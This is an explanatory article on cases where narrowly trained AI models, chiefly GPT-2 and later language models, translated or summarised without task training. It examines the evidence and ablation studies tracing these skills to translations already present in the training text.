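# Historical cases of narrowly trained models that displayed unexpected breadth

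## What narrow training means, and three kinds of unexpected breadth

Some AI systems have turned out to do more than the one task their developers trained them to do. A machine-learning model is a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to lower or raise one measured quantity, the training objective, which can be as simple as the error in guessing the next word of a text. Four cases are well known. OpenAI trained GPT-2, a 2019 language model, only to predict text, but it could also produce rough translations and summaries. From about 2022, researchers reported that language models trained partly on computer code reasoned better on problems unrelated to programming. AlphaZero, a 2017 DeepMind program, beat leading programs at chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. In 2024 OpenAI presented its video generator Sora as a step towards simulating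 the physical world, and a year later Google DeepMind reported that its video generator Veo 3 could solve visual puzzles.

People who assess AI systems cite such cases because they suggest that a model's training objective doesn't set the limits of its ability, so the training record alone can't reveal every danger. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a policy paper on the most capable models, describes an "Unexpected Capabilities Problem" in which dangerous capabilities can arise without anyone predicting or detecting them, so a developer may not know which harms to guard against. Companies cite the same kind of result as a sign of progress. On its product page for Sora, OpenAI called the ability to understand and simulate the real world "an important milestone for achieving AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Both interpretations assume that narrow training led to broad ability, but the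 word "narrow" is imprecise.

### Narrow objective, narrow data, narrow use

Training can be narrow in its objective, in its data, or in the use the developer intends for the model, and it is often narrow in one of these ways but not in others. GPT-2, for example, had a single objective but varied data. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, by Radford, Wu and colleagues, describes a dataset built by following 45 million links that Reddit users had posted and others had approved, and keeping the text of about 8 million documents. Most earlier language models had been trained on one kind of text, such as news or fiction. Radford and colleagues suspected that training on single tasks in single domains was a major reason why AI systems remained "narrow experts", and they deliberately chose varied pages in the hope of including incidental demonstrations of many different tasks.

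AlphaZero is close to the opposite. Each of its networks learned to win a single game by playing against itself, so it was narrow in every respect. Sora resembles GPT-2. OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024) says that Sora was trained to predict clean patches of video from noisy ones, using videos and images of many kinds. In the code case, the objective is ordinary text prediction, and only the code that developers add to the training data is narrow.

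A narrow use is the weakest of these limits. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game whose makers had adapted GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. The game had a narrow purpose, but its underlying model was still broad, so players could get it to discuss any topic with the right inputs.

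European law instead classifies a model by what it can do. The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, however the provider places it on the market (quoted in Open Future, 2025). According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model above the Commission's threshold for training compute may exceptionally fall outside the definition if it lacks significant generality, and a model below it may still qualify. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) points out that nobody has defined significant generality, although the guidelines give weather modelling as an example of a specific task that probably keeps a model out of scope.

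### The next-token objective

GPT-2's objective is short enough to write down. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a text $x$ made up of tokens $s_1, \ldots, s_n$, the model's probability for the whole text is the product of its probabilities for each token given the ones before it:

$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i \mid s_1, \ldots, s_{i-1})$$

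Training adjusts the weights so that real text gets a higher probability. Take the sentence "The French for cat is chat", count each word as one token, and suppose a half-trained model gives these probabilities (the numbers are invented):

| Text so far | Next token | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | The | 0.05 |
| The | French | 0.002 |
| The French | for | 0.01 |
| The French for | cat | 0.001 |
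| The French for cat | is | 0.5 |
| The French for cat is | chat | 0.2 |

The product is 0.0000000001, or one in ten billion. Because such products become tiny, developers work with the negative logarithm, called the loss, which here is about 23.0. A lower loss is better. If further training raises the last probability from 0.2 to 0.8 and leaves the rest alone, the loss falls to about 21.6. A model that links "cat" to "chat" scores better on this sentence than one that does not, even though the formula contains no term for translation. A model that has memorised the sentence also scores better, so the loss on this one sentence cannot be used to distinguish memorising from learning the link.

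Radford and colleagues make the argument in general form. Performing a task means producing the right output given an input and a statement of the task, and ordinary text can contain all three in a row: an instruction to translate, an English sentence, and its French version. Training a dedicated translation system would count errors only on the French part, while next-token training counts errors on every token, including the French ones. A model that predicted the whole sequence as well as possible would therefore also translate as well as possible. This reasoning applies to a perfect model, so how much translation a real model learns has to be tested. In Radford and colleagues' preliminary experiments, large enough models did learn several tasks this way, but much more slowly than with explicit training, and real web pages are far messier than these neat sequences.

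### Terms for the experiments

A researcher who wants a trained language model to translate can fine-tune it, which means changing its weights by training it further on translation examples, typically thousands or more. Or she can leave the weights alone and use only a prompt. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the GPT-3 paper, calls this second approach zero-shot if the prompt contains only an instruction, and few-shot if it also contains some worked examples, usually 10 to 100 in the paper's experiments. Older papers use the terms more loosely. Radford and colleagues called all of GPT-2's results zero-shot, but their translation prompts contained pairs of English and French sentences, which makes those results few-shot by the later definition. Their summarization test was much closer to true zero-shot, because they added only the cue "TL;DR:" after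 each article. Brown and colleagues also left open whether a model given examples learns the task on the spot or recognises something it saw in training.

Weight transfer means reusing the weights learned on one task for another, either unchanged or as a starting point for more training. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of using what a network has learned from recognising objects in images to recognise activities in videos.

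An ablation removes one component and measures what changes. In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) built a training corpus of about 10 trillion tokens and compared models trained on all of it with models trained without the code. They replaced the code with more of all the other data to keep the total the same, so their comparison measures whether code helps more than the text that replaced it, not whether code helps at all.

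Most tests in machine learning use new examples of the same kind as the training examples. An out-of-distribution test uses cases outside that range, and a model's score can depend greatly on how far outside they are. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, used one such test called COGS, in which a model turns English sentences into logical formulas. The training sentences might mention a hedgehog only as the object of a verb, and the test then makes the hedgehog the subject. In earlier work, models of similar size got nearly 90% of such cases right. But their accuracy was close to zero when the test used new grammatical structures, such as a phrase like "on the mat" attached to a subject after training had attached it only to objects.

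### Three findings that all get called transfer

People use "transfer" for at least three different results: an untrained skill, a cross-domain gain and algorithm reuse. The distinction matters in practice because an untrained skill is available to everyone who uses the model, while algorithm reuse produces nothing until someone does another training run.

An untrained skill is a task that a model performs with its existing weights although nobody set out to train it for that task. GPT-2's translation and summarization count, at least provisionally, as do the video generators' skills. The evidence has to show that the weights stayed fixed, that no training stage aimed at the task, and that the skill is in the model itself. The last condition is easy to overlook. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) tested Veo 3 through a Google service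 in which a language model rewrites the user's prompt before the video generator receives it. They concede that for some tasks, including Sudoku, the solution probably came from the language model. For mazes, symmetry puzzles and robot navigation, they checked that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong language model, could not reliably find the answer from the image alone. This is decent evidence that the video generator solved those tasks itself, though Gemini 2.5 Pro was only a stand-in for the service's rewriter.

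A skill that nobody set out to train may still have had examples in the training data. GPT-2's web pages, for instance, contained French phrases with English translations beside them. Finding such examples changes the explanation of the skill but doesn't make it less real. OpenAI reports that people and objects in Sora's videos move consistently through three-dimensional space as the camera turns, but this may not be a separate skill, since a model has to get it right to predict clean video well. Veo 3's ability to detect edges in a photograph on request is a clearer departure from the training task.

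The claim about code is different because it concerns a cross-domain gain, in which adding one kind of data improves performance on another kind of task. Establishing such a gain requires at least two models that differ only in their data. The early evidence fell well short of that. Fu and Khot conjectured in 2022 that training on code was partly responsible for the better reasoning of a later series of GPT-3 models, but outsiders could not know what else OpenAI had changed from the earlier series. Even open pairs such as Llama 2 and Code Llama do not settle the question, as Petty and colleagues explain, because the code version is the plain version with extra training and has therefore seen more data in total. *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (2023) concluded that code improves general reasoning, but Petty and colleagues raise a similar objection, that the model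 with code had seen about 42 billion tokens and the language-only models about 26.5 billion.

Petty and colleagues controlled for this in two ways. In their competitive setting every model saw 132 billion tokens and code displaced ordinary language. A drop in some skill might then come from the missing language and not from the code. In their additive setting the language stayed at 132 billion tokens and the code came on top, so that for a share $m$ of code the total was

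$$N_{\text{total}} = \frac{N_{\text{language}}}{1-m}$$

At half code, the total is 264 billion tokens, so a gain might come simply from more data. To separate the effect of code from that of data volume, they also trained models on equally large amounts of language alone. A gain that holds up in both comparisons is hard to explain by volume, but it may still depend on what counts as code. Zhao and colleagues removed only standalone programs, kept documents that mix code with explanation, and found no general gain in reasoning from code defined this way. The code case is therefore only a provisional example of a cross-domain gain.

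AlphaZero is an example of algorithm reuse: one training method succeeded in several games, with a new network for each. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, trained "a separate instance" per game from random weights, so its strength at shogi doesn't show how well the chess network could play shogi. Bommasani and colleagues describe how, over three decades, AI researchers came to share first learning algorithms across applications, then network designs, and finally trained models. AlphaZero shares the algorithm and the design across games. To support a claim of algorithm reuse, the method and its settings must stay essentially the same across domains, and the resulting systems must compete with strong specialists in each. Showing weight transfer would require a different experiment, such as starting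 shogi training from the chess weights and checking whether it goes faster than from random ones.

### Unexpected by whom

A result can be unexpected because the developers did not intend it, because they did not predict it, or because the field as a whole did not predict it. GPT-2's breadth was intended, since Radford and colleagues wanted more general systems and speculated that a large enough language model would begin to perform the tasks demonstrated in its training text. But its ability in French surprised them, because they had deliberately filtered out non-English pages. There was a partial precedent in a 2018 model that was trained to write Wikipedia articles and learned to translate names between languages. They cite that model as an inspiration.

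AlphaZero's developers also intended its breadth, since they set out to apply one method to three games. The result may have surprised others in the field, as Silver and colleagues present it as a challenge to a widely held belief that the older style of search was inherently better for chess and shogi. Sora's report calls its simulation abilities "purely phenomena of scale", meaning that nobody built in special machinery for objects or three-dimensional space. This is a claim about how Sora was engineered, not about what OpenAI expected. The same report names language models, with their general abilities from internet-scale data, as its inspiration, so OpenAI seems to have been looking for something similar. Developers usually included code in training data to make models better at programming, and the idea that it helped reasoning elsewhere came later, as an explanation for models that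 already existed.

Writers on the subject do not always distinguish these senses. Bommasani and colleagues describe GPT-3's ability to pick up a task from its prompt as "neither specifically trained for nor anticipated to arise". The ability may well have been unforeseen when GPT-2 was new, but Brown and colleagues, who built GPT-3, had already seen a weak form of it in GPT-2. They thought it plausible that the ability would grow with size, and write that they trained GPT-3 to test this.

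Still, developers have trouble predicting particular skills. Ganguli and colleagues explain that the average loss over a broad body of text falls smoothly and predictably as models grow, but any one task is a tiny slice of that text, so performance on it can change abruptly while the average barely moves. They compare this to weather, where a single day is harder to forecast than a season. In the GPT-3 family, models with fewer than 6 billion parameters (weights) got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time, while the 13-billion-parameter model managed 8% and the 175-billion-parameter model 80%. Someone also had to think of testing addition, since a finished model can have a skill its developers don't know about until an input happens to require it.

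## How GPT-2 translated and summarised without being trained to

GPT-2 is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. It has about 1.5 billion weights in 48 layers and predicts each token from up to 1,024 earlier ones. Radford and colleagues also trained three smaller versions, the smallest with 117 million weights. GPT-2's scores come from a model that, like the other three, would have improved with more training on the same data.

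That data, which they named WebText, came to 40 gigabytes of text. A Reddit link counted as approved if it had at least 3 karma, the site's score for how well users like a post. Radford and colleagues had tried Common Crawl, a much larger public archive of the web, but found a lot of unintelligible text in it. An earlier team had handled this by keeping only the Common Crawl documents most similar to its test questions. Radford's team decided against that because they did not want to assume which tasks the model would perform. The decision supports the claim that GPT-2's skills were untrained, since nobody picked pages for their translations or summaries. Radford's team also removed non-English pages and Wikipedia, which many standard tests draw on.

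### From predicting text to performing tasks

Probability notation clarifies the argument that a perfect text predictor would also translate as well as possible. A system built for one task learns p(output | input), the probability of each possible output given an input. A general system has to learn p(output | input, task), because the right output for the same English paragraph could be a translation, a summary or the answer to a question.

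Some earlier researchers had built separate components to tell a system which task to do. McCann and colleagues showed in 2018 that ordinary language would do instead, by training one model on examples that stated the task in words. The next-token loss on such an example splits into two parts:

$$-\log p(\text{task}, \text{input}, \text{output}) = -\log p(\text{task}, \text{input}) - \log p(\text{output} \mid \text{input}, \text{task})$$

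The second part is the loss that a dedicated translation system minimises. A model flexible enough to fit both parts can improve either one without worsening the other, so the model with the lowest possible total loss also has the lowest possible translation loss.

Web pages often imply a task without stating it. A page might quote a politician in French and continue with "which means". To predict the next words well, a model has to infer from the context that a translation comes next and then produce it. Radford and colleagues called this "unsupervised multitask learning", "unsupervised" because nobody labels the tasks.

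A language detector found only about 10 megabytes of French in WebText, or one part in 4,000. A model that ignored French would therefore have had almost the same average loss as one that learned it. GPT-2 was poor at French, as this small difference would suggest.

### The prompts

For translation, Radford and colleagues supplied pairs in the format "english sentence = french sentence", then a new English sentence and an equals sign. With invented sentences, such a prompt looks like this:

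```
The cat is black. = Le chat est noir.
Where is the station? = Où est la gare ?
I would like some bread. =
```

GPT-2 continued the text by choosing the most probable token at each step, and the first sentence it produced counted as its translation. This would now be called a few-shot test because the prompt included example pairs, which made it clear that French should follow the equals sign.

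For summaries, the prompt was a news article followed by "TL;DR:", short for "too long; didn't read". Internet users put this before a short version of a long post, so it occurs naturally on the web as a label for summaries. GPT-2 then generated 100 tokens, choosing each at random from the two most probable candidates, which made it less likely to repeat itself or copy the article. The first three sentences counted as the summary.

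A third test used CoQA, a collection of documents with conversations about them. The prompt contained a document, the conversation so far and the cue "A:", and GPT-2 had to supply the next answer.

### How BLEU and ROUGE work

BLEU is the traditional score for translations and ROUGE for summaries. Both count the words and phrases that a system's output shares with a reference text written by a person. Suppose the reference translation is "the minister resigned on Monday after a long debate" and the system produces "the minister quit on Monday after a debate". Seven of the system's eight words appear in the reference, as do four of its seven two-word sequences, two of its six three-word sequences and one of its five four-word sequences. BLEU combines these four fractions, $p_1$ to $p_4$, with a penalty $B$ for output that is too short:

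$$\text{BLEU} = 100 \times B \times (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

If the output has $c$ words and the reference has $r$, then $B$ is $e^{1-r/c}$ when the output is shorter and 1 otherwise. Here the four fractions give 0.427, the penalty $B$ is 0.882, and the score is about 37.7. A real test adds up the counts over all its sentences before taking the fractions. A good translation can score far below 100, as this example does, but a score of 5 means longer phrases almost never match.

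ROUGE also accounts for how much of the reference the output covers. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, ROUGE-2 counts shared two-word sequences, and ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Researchers usually report each as an F1 score, which is twice the number of matches divided by the combined length of the two texts. If the two sentences about the minister were summaries, ROUGE-1 would be 2 × 7 / (8 + 9), or 82.4 out of 100. ROUGE-2 would be 53.3, and ROUGE-L would also be 82.4.

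Neither score measures meaning. "Quit" counts as an error when the reference has "resigned", while a summary that gets one number wrong loses very little. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent's Hunyuan team on its translation models, includes recent figures on how well such scores agree with human raters, where 1 is perfect agreement. The figures come from WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, whose test sets are standard in the field. For ranking whole systems, a BLEU variant called spBLEU reached 0.885 and the best language-model judge reached 0.924. For individual translations, spBLEU reached 0.566 and the best judge 0.744. BLEU is therefore adequate for showing that one system is far behind another, which is most of what is needed to interpret GPT-2's results.

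### What GPT-2 scored

On the 2014 WMT test set, GPT-2 scored 5 BLEU from English into French, slightly worse than replacing each English word with a French one from an automatically built dictionary. It scored 11.5 from French into English, and Radford and colleagues attribute the difference to its very strong grasp of English. That score beat several early systems for unsupervised translation, which learn from separate collections of text in each language without translated pairs, but the best unsupervised system of the time scored 33.5.

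The translation scores were low, but they surprised Radford and colleagues, apparently because the model could translate at all after training on so little French. Only 10 megabytes of French were left in WebText, and researchers working on unsupervised translation commonly used about 500 times as much. Some of the French in WebText did, however, appear right beside its English equivalent.

The summaries were no better. The test used articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and these are the F1 scores:

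| Method | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best trained system | 41.22 | 18.68 | 38.34 | 32.75 |
| First three sentences of the article | 40.38 | 17.66 | 36.62 | 31.55 |
| Older trained neural network | 31.33 | 11.81 | 28.83 | 23.99 |
| GPT-2 with "TL;DR:" | 29.34 | 8.27 | 26.58 | 21.40 |
| Three random sentences from the article | 28.78 | 8.63 | 25.52 | 20.98 |
| GPT-2 without the cue | 21.58 | 4.03 | 19.47 | 15.03 |

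GPT-2's average score is only 0.42 points above the average for three sentences picked at random from the article, and on two-word sequences it scored lower than the random sentences. The comparison is a little harsh because the random sentences keep the journalist's phrasing, while GPT-2 wrote its own. Still, Radford and colleagues found that GPT-2's summaries often focused on the last part of an article and confused details, such as how many cars were in a crash or whether a logo was on a hat or a shirt.

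The last row is better evidence of a skill than the comparison with random sentences. With the same model and articles, removing "TL;DR:" lowered the average by 6.4 points. Given only an article, GPT-2 presumably continues the story and adds material that isn't in the reference summary. With the cue, it tends to go back over what the article has already covered. So GPT-2 had learned that "TL;DR:" introduces a restatement, even if its restatements were bad.

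GPT-2's best result was on CoQA, where it scored 55 F1, a measure of the overlap between its answers and the correct ones. That matched or beat three of four baseline systems, which had trained on more than 127,000 question-and-answer pairs that GPT-2 never used. People score about 89, and the best system trained for the task came close to that. Some of GPT-2's success came from shortcuts, such as answering a "who" question with any name in the document. Radford and colleagues checked whether the test material appeared in WebText, GPT-2's training text. About 15% of the documents in CoQA's news portion did, but they estimate that this raised the overall score by no more than about 1 point. WebText could not have contained the questions and answers, because CoQA came out after they had stopped collecting links. They report no similar check for the translation sentences or the news articles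 in the summary test.

GPT-2 correctly answered 4.1% of factual questions when it had no document to consult, while systems that could look up documents got 30 to 50% right. Radford and colleagues call its summaries "rudimentary" and its performance without task training "still far from use-able" in practice. They claim only that a text predictor begins to learn such tasks. The effect of the cue and the CoQA score support that claim, though the summary score alone would hardly do so.

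### GPT-3's translation scores

In 2020 Brown and colleagues repeated the French test with GPT-3, which has more than 100 times as many weights. Its prompts contained an instruction alone, one worked example, or several:

| BLEU on the 2014 French test | Into French | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, with example pairs | 5 | 11.5 |
| GPT-3, instruction only | 25.2 | 21.2 |
| GPT-3, one example | 28.3 | 33.7 |
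| GPT-3, few-shot | 32.6 | 39.2 |

When translating into English, GPT-3 had a higher few-shot score than any earlier unsupervised system. It also beat the best score Brown and colleagues could find for a system trained on translated pairs, although they doubted that this was the true record. When translating into French, it remained well behind systems trained on translated pairs, the best of which had scored 45.6. It did worse from English into Romanian, scoring 21.0, more than 10 points below earlier unsupervised systems. Brown and colleagues suspected that the cause was the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, because they had reused GPT-2's, which OpenAI had designed around English text.

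The improvement over GPT-2 cannot be attributed to size alone, because the training data had also changed. Brown and colleagues did not filter out other languages, and about 7% of the words in GPT-3's training data were not English. GPT-3's French therefore no longer came only from text that a filter had missed.

The scores in the table also depend on the prompt. Adding a single example raised GPT-3's score for translating into English by 12.5 points without changing its weights, so the instruction alone had brought out only part of its ability. GPT-2's scores may also understate its ability, since they come from only one way of prompting it.

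### Language models in current translation tests

Language models now lead in machine translation. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, compared 60 systems, including general-purpose language models, specialised translation models and online translation services. They chose difficult texts and, for 16 language pairs, had people rate the translations. For most pairs, the raters marked each error, then scored the passage from 0 to 100. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model, was the best machine system or tied for best in 14 of the 16 pairs. It was given whole documents with a plain instruction and no examples, a harder test than GPT-2's.

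Human translations were in the top group for only six of the 15 language pairs that had them. Kocmi and colleagues caution that agencies produced these translations under ordinary conditions, without the editing a published book would get, and that raters may simply prefer a certain style. People were still clearly ahead in some languages. The human translation from English into Icelandic scored 87.5, while Gemini's scored 77.6.

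For Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, the top system, Gemini, scored only 9.8 out of 100, and many systems produced Swahili instead. But the human translation scored only 9.6, and the raters agreed with one another very little, so the ratings may have been flawed as well as the translations. Systems asked for Egyptian Arabic tended to produce standard written Arabic.

These results don't show that today's models translate without being trained to. Kocmi and colleagues placed Gemini in a category that allows undisclosed training methods, and outsiders can't tell how much it was trained on translation. Many of its competitors certainly were, since most teams used language models and the most common method was to fine-tune them. One of these fine-tuned models, the 14-billion-parameter Algharb, scored 88.4 to Gemini's 83.8 in translating from English into Chinese. It is now normal to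 build a translation system by taking a text predictor and training it on translation.

*North Small Translate* (2026), Cohere's technical report on its translation model, describes an older WMT test set as mostly "solved" by the best systems and judges the 2026 set significantly more difficult. In *Hy-MT3*, Tencent's team ran recent models on 20 of the 2026 set's language pairs and had two language models score the results out of 100. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash came first with 92.6 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max second with 91.3. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 89.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 89.2, Google's Gemini 4 Argon 87.1 and Microsoft's translation service 66.5.

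DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was also one of the two judges, and the other was an older Qwen model. With an OpenAI model as judge, the DeepSeek and Qwen models still led GPT-6.1 Sol by about two points. Automatic rankings have been misleading before. In 2025 a system built on Tencent's Hunyuan model came first on automatic scores in all but one language pair, but human raters placed it considerably lower. Kocmi and colleagues suspect this happened because its developers had used similar automatic scores to train it. The order of the leading models in Tencent's comparison is therefore uncertain, but flaws in automatic scoring are much less likely to explain their lead of 20 points or more over Microsoft's service.

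## Translations and summaries already present in the training text

The 10 megabytes of French left in WebText were a tiny fraction of GPT-2's training data, but at about six bytes a word, they come to some 1.7 million words, or 17 novels of 100,000 words each. The language filter removed whole pages, so most of the remaining French was presumably inside English pages, where writers often translate what they quote.

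Radford and colleagues print six such passages from WebText. One is a news report that quotes a Canadian politician in French, then continues with "which translates as" and an English version. In others, the English follows in square brackets or after the word "or". One gives the incorrect French "As-tu aller au cinéma?" for "Did you go to the movies?"; the correct form is "Es-tu allé au cinéma ?". In five of the six, the French comes before the English, and GPT-2 also translated better in that direction. Six hand-picked passages can't establish which order was more common, but later experiments suggest the order can matter a great deal.

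GPT-2 had certainly seen translations. But Radford and colleagues neither counted them nor trained a second model without them, so their audit can't show how much the translations contributed. Other researchers have since done both with other models.

### "TL;DR" on Reddit

The likely source of summaries is Reddit, where many users put "TL;DR" before a summary at the end of a long post. A model can better predict the words after this label if it uses the main points of the text above, so next-token training favours summarising there. In *TL;DR*, Völske, Potthast and colleagues (2017) used this habit to collect summaries that users had written of their own posts. Their corpus, Webis-TLDR-17, contains about 4 million pairs of posts and summaries from 2006 to 2016, according to Webis (2017), the research group that publishes it.

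The habit was therefore common, but it is less clear how often it appeared in GPT-2's training text. WebText consists of pages that Reddit users linked to, not their own posts, and Radford and colleagues did not count how often the label appears there. Völske and colleagues thought their method would probably work on other social media and on general collections of web pages, which suggests that the label was in use well beyond Reddit. Some users follow the label with a question, a request for help or a judgement instead of a summary, according to the description of the corpus on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets.

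GPT-2's summaries got much worse without the cue, so it must have learned the cue's meaning from somewhere in WebText. This evidence is indirect because Radford and colleagues did not train a model on text without the cue, whereas several experiments of that kind now exist for translation.

### Counting translations in PaLM's training data

Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, studied PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion weights that translated well even though nobody had deliberately given it translation examples. They suspected that the cause was "incidental bilingualism", their term for a model's unplanned exposure to two languages within one training example. Some of these examples contain parallel text, which is a passage and its translation in the same document.

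PaLM's training data came to 780 billion tokens, too much for anyone to read, so Briakou and colleagues searched it in stages. They first split it into pieces of up to 2,048 tokens, each from a single document. A program then labelled the language of every token. They counted a piece as bilingual if it had an unbroken stretch of English and another of a different language, and 1.4% of the pieces did. The search covered 44 languages besides English.

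The researchers then read 100 of the English-French pieces themselves. Twenty contained translations, and another 20 had related content, such as a paraphrase in the other language. In 55, the two languages appeared together without any translation, for example when an English article cited French book titles or unrelated texts shared a web page. The remaining five were errors.

They found translations automatically with a program that turns each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings, whatever their language. Within each bilingual piece, they matched sentences to their nearest neighbours in the other language and kept the pairs that were close enough. They found at least one pair in 0.34% of all pieces, and more than 30 million pairs in total. Each of the 44 languages had thousands. The true number is higher, because the search ignored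 translations of single words and phrases, as well as translations between two languages other than English.

The pairs were also good translations. Briakou and colleagues trained an ordinary translation system from scratch on 3.3 million of the French-English pairs, and it scored 37.3 BLEU. A system trained on an equal number of pairs from a standard translation training set scored 38.1.

Languages with more text in PaLM's training data also had more translations, with a correlation of 0.94. PaLM's scores alone therefore can't show whether it translates French better than Khmer because it was trained on more French text or because it was trained on more French translations. Separating the two explanations requires removing the translations and retraining the model.

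### Removing the translations

Briakou and colleagues did this with smaller versions of PaLM, which had 1 billion and 8 billion weights. Examples that contained translations made up 0.5% of the training data. They replaced these with other bilingual text, so every model trained on the same amount. The table gives average BLEU scores from French, German, Spanish and Italian into English:

| Training text | 1 billion weights, instruction only | 1 billion, five examples | 8 billion, instruction only | 8 billion, five examples |
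|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 12.5 | 14.8 | 24.0 | 30.4 |
| Translations removed | 5.1 | 8.9 | 22.2 | 27.4 |
| Loss | 7.4 | 5.9 | 1.8 | 3.0 |

Removing 0.5% of the training data cut the smaller model's zero-shot score by more than half, but cut the larger model's by less than a tenth. The larger model clearly depended less on the translations, though it probably needed more training, since both models were trained on the same number of examples.

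Briakou and colleagues also trained both sizes on English alone, as far as their filters could ensure. On the same zero-shot test, the smaller model scored 1.1 and the larger one 17.3, though only for languages in the Latin alphabet. They suggest two possible reasons, that these languages resemble English and that some foreign text had slipped past the filters. The limit to the Latin alphabet fits both explanations, because a filter is much less likely to mistake Russian or Chinese for English, so the text that slipped through was probably mostly in Latin letters too. Both models trained on the same remaining foreign text, but the larger one learned far more from it.

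### Prompts in the target language

The translations in PaLM's data often came with labels. Some named the language in English, such as "French:", which is how researchers usually prompt a model to translate. Others used the language's own name for itself, such as "Français:". Briakou and colleagues tried both kinds of label in prompts to the full-size PaLM and measured its translations out of English with chrF, a score from 0 to 100 that compares short strings of characters instead of words.

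With no worked examples, changing the labels from English to the languages' own names raised the average from 31.1 to 45.0, mainly because PaLM wrote in the right language more often (97% of the time, up from 69%). With five examples in the prompt, the average was 50.3 with either kind of label. PaLM could therefore translate much better than the usual zero-shot prompt suggested, and the native labels revealed this without any change to its weights. For translation into English, scores fell slightly with native labels.

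For languages such as Russian and Korean, native labels worked much better with PaLM than English labels, even though English labels were more common in its data. This is probably because a Korean word is a strong sign that more Korean will follow, rather than because PaLM had memorised the native labels from parallel text. A model can learn this pattern from ordinary Korean text.

### Separating sentences from their translations

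Parallel text has two ingredients: sentences in both languages, and their position next to each other. Qorib, Li and Ng (2025), in *Just Go Parallel*, tested these separately. They trained models with 1.1 billion weights on up to 167 billion tokens of mostly English text and added Indonesian and Chinese in different ways, each time taking out an equal amount of other text. In one version, each foreign sentence came right before or after its English translation. In another, the same sentences were all present, but a random English sentence followed each foreign one. These are the BLEU scores with five examples in the prompt:

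| Added text | English to Indonesian | Indonesian to English | English to Chinese | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Foreign sentences only | 2.5 | 9.8 | 1.7 | 4.3 |
| Both languages, translations separated | 3.3 | 13.9 | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| Both languages, translations adjacent | 31.8 | 33.7 | 23.2 | 12.5 |

Moving the same sentences next to each other added 10 to 28 points. Part of the gain could come from the format, because the adjacent pairs carried labels like those in the test prompts. But the five examples in each prompt also showed the format, and the gap remained. Qorib and colleagues ran each version only once, though differences this large are unlikely to be chance.

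Adding Indonesian sentences without translations raised the score for translating into English from 1.0 to 9.8, so position was not the only factor.

Qorib and colleagues also trained models on adjacent pairs in one direction only, at the end of training. The model that had seen English followed by Indonesian scored 44.2 in that direction without any examples, but only 0.07 in the opposite direction, worse than the model with no added pairs. It seems to have learned to imitate a particular sequence rather than learned that two sentences mean the same thing. The experiment may exaggerate the effect of order, because a final stage of training in which every translation ends in Indonesian could also have suppressed abilities the model already had. If order matters even half as much on ordinary web pages, a surplus of French-first passages in WebText would help explain why GPT-2 was better at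 translating into English.

Qorib and colleagues' last analysis is closer to GPT-2's situation because it concerns translations that nobody added on purpose. For the model with no added pairs, they checked whether each foreign word in the test had ever appeared in the same 2,048 tokens of training text as its English equivalent. Words that had appeared with their equivalents were more often translated correctly than equally frequent words that had not. This is only a correlation, and words that writers tend to gloss may be easier for other reasons.

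### Removing every bilingual document

Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough of these ablations in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*. They trained twelve models from scratch, each with 1.35 billion weights, on equal amounts of English and either German, Spanish or French. For each language, they trained one model on ordinary web text, one on the same text without its bilingual documents, and two on the filtered text with one type of bilingual document put back.

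Bilingual documents made up about 2% of the text. Only 14% of these were parallel, such as doctoral theses with abstracts in two languages, online dictionaries and Airbnb listings. Another 72% mixed languages without systematic translation, as forum discussions often do, and the rest combined unrelated text. All the tests used five examples in the prompt:

| BLEU | Ordinary web text | No bilingual documents | Parallel documents restored | Mixed documents restored |
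|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 16.2 | 5.0 | 17.0 | 4.6 |
| German to English | 24.6 | 14.5 | 21.3 | 14.9 |
| English to Spanish | 17.7 | 6.6 | 17.3 | 11.4 |
| Spanish to English | 21.4 | 8.3 | 20.1 | 16.0 |
| English to French | 25.4 | 12.1 | 22.7 | 17.4 |
| French to English | 28.6 | 15.3 | 28.8 | 18.7 |
| Average as reported | 22.3 | 9.8 | 20.2 | 12.4 |

The last three averages are slightly too low. The scores above them average 10.3, 21.2 and 13.8, but the pattern is the same either way. Removing 2% of the documents cut translation scores by more than half, and restoring the parallel documents, about 0.3% of the text, recovered most of the loss. Mixed documents didn't improve German scores but noticeably improved Spanish and French ones. Shao and colleagues count articles with foreign quotations as mixed documents, so some of these may have contained short translations like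 the ones in WebText.

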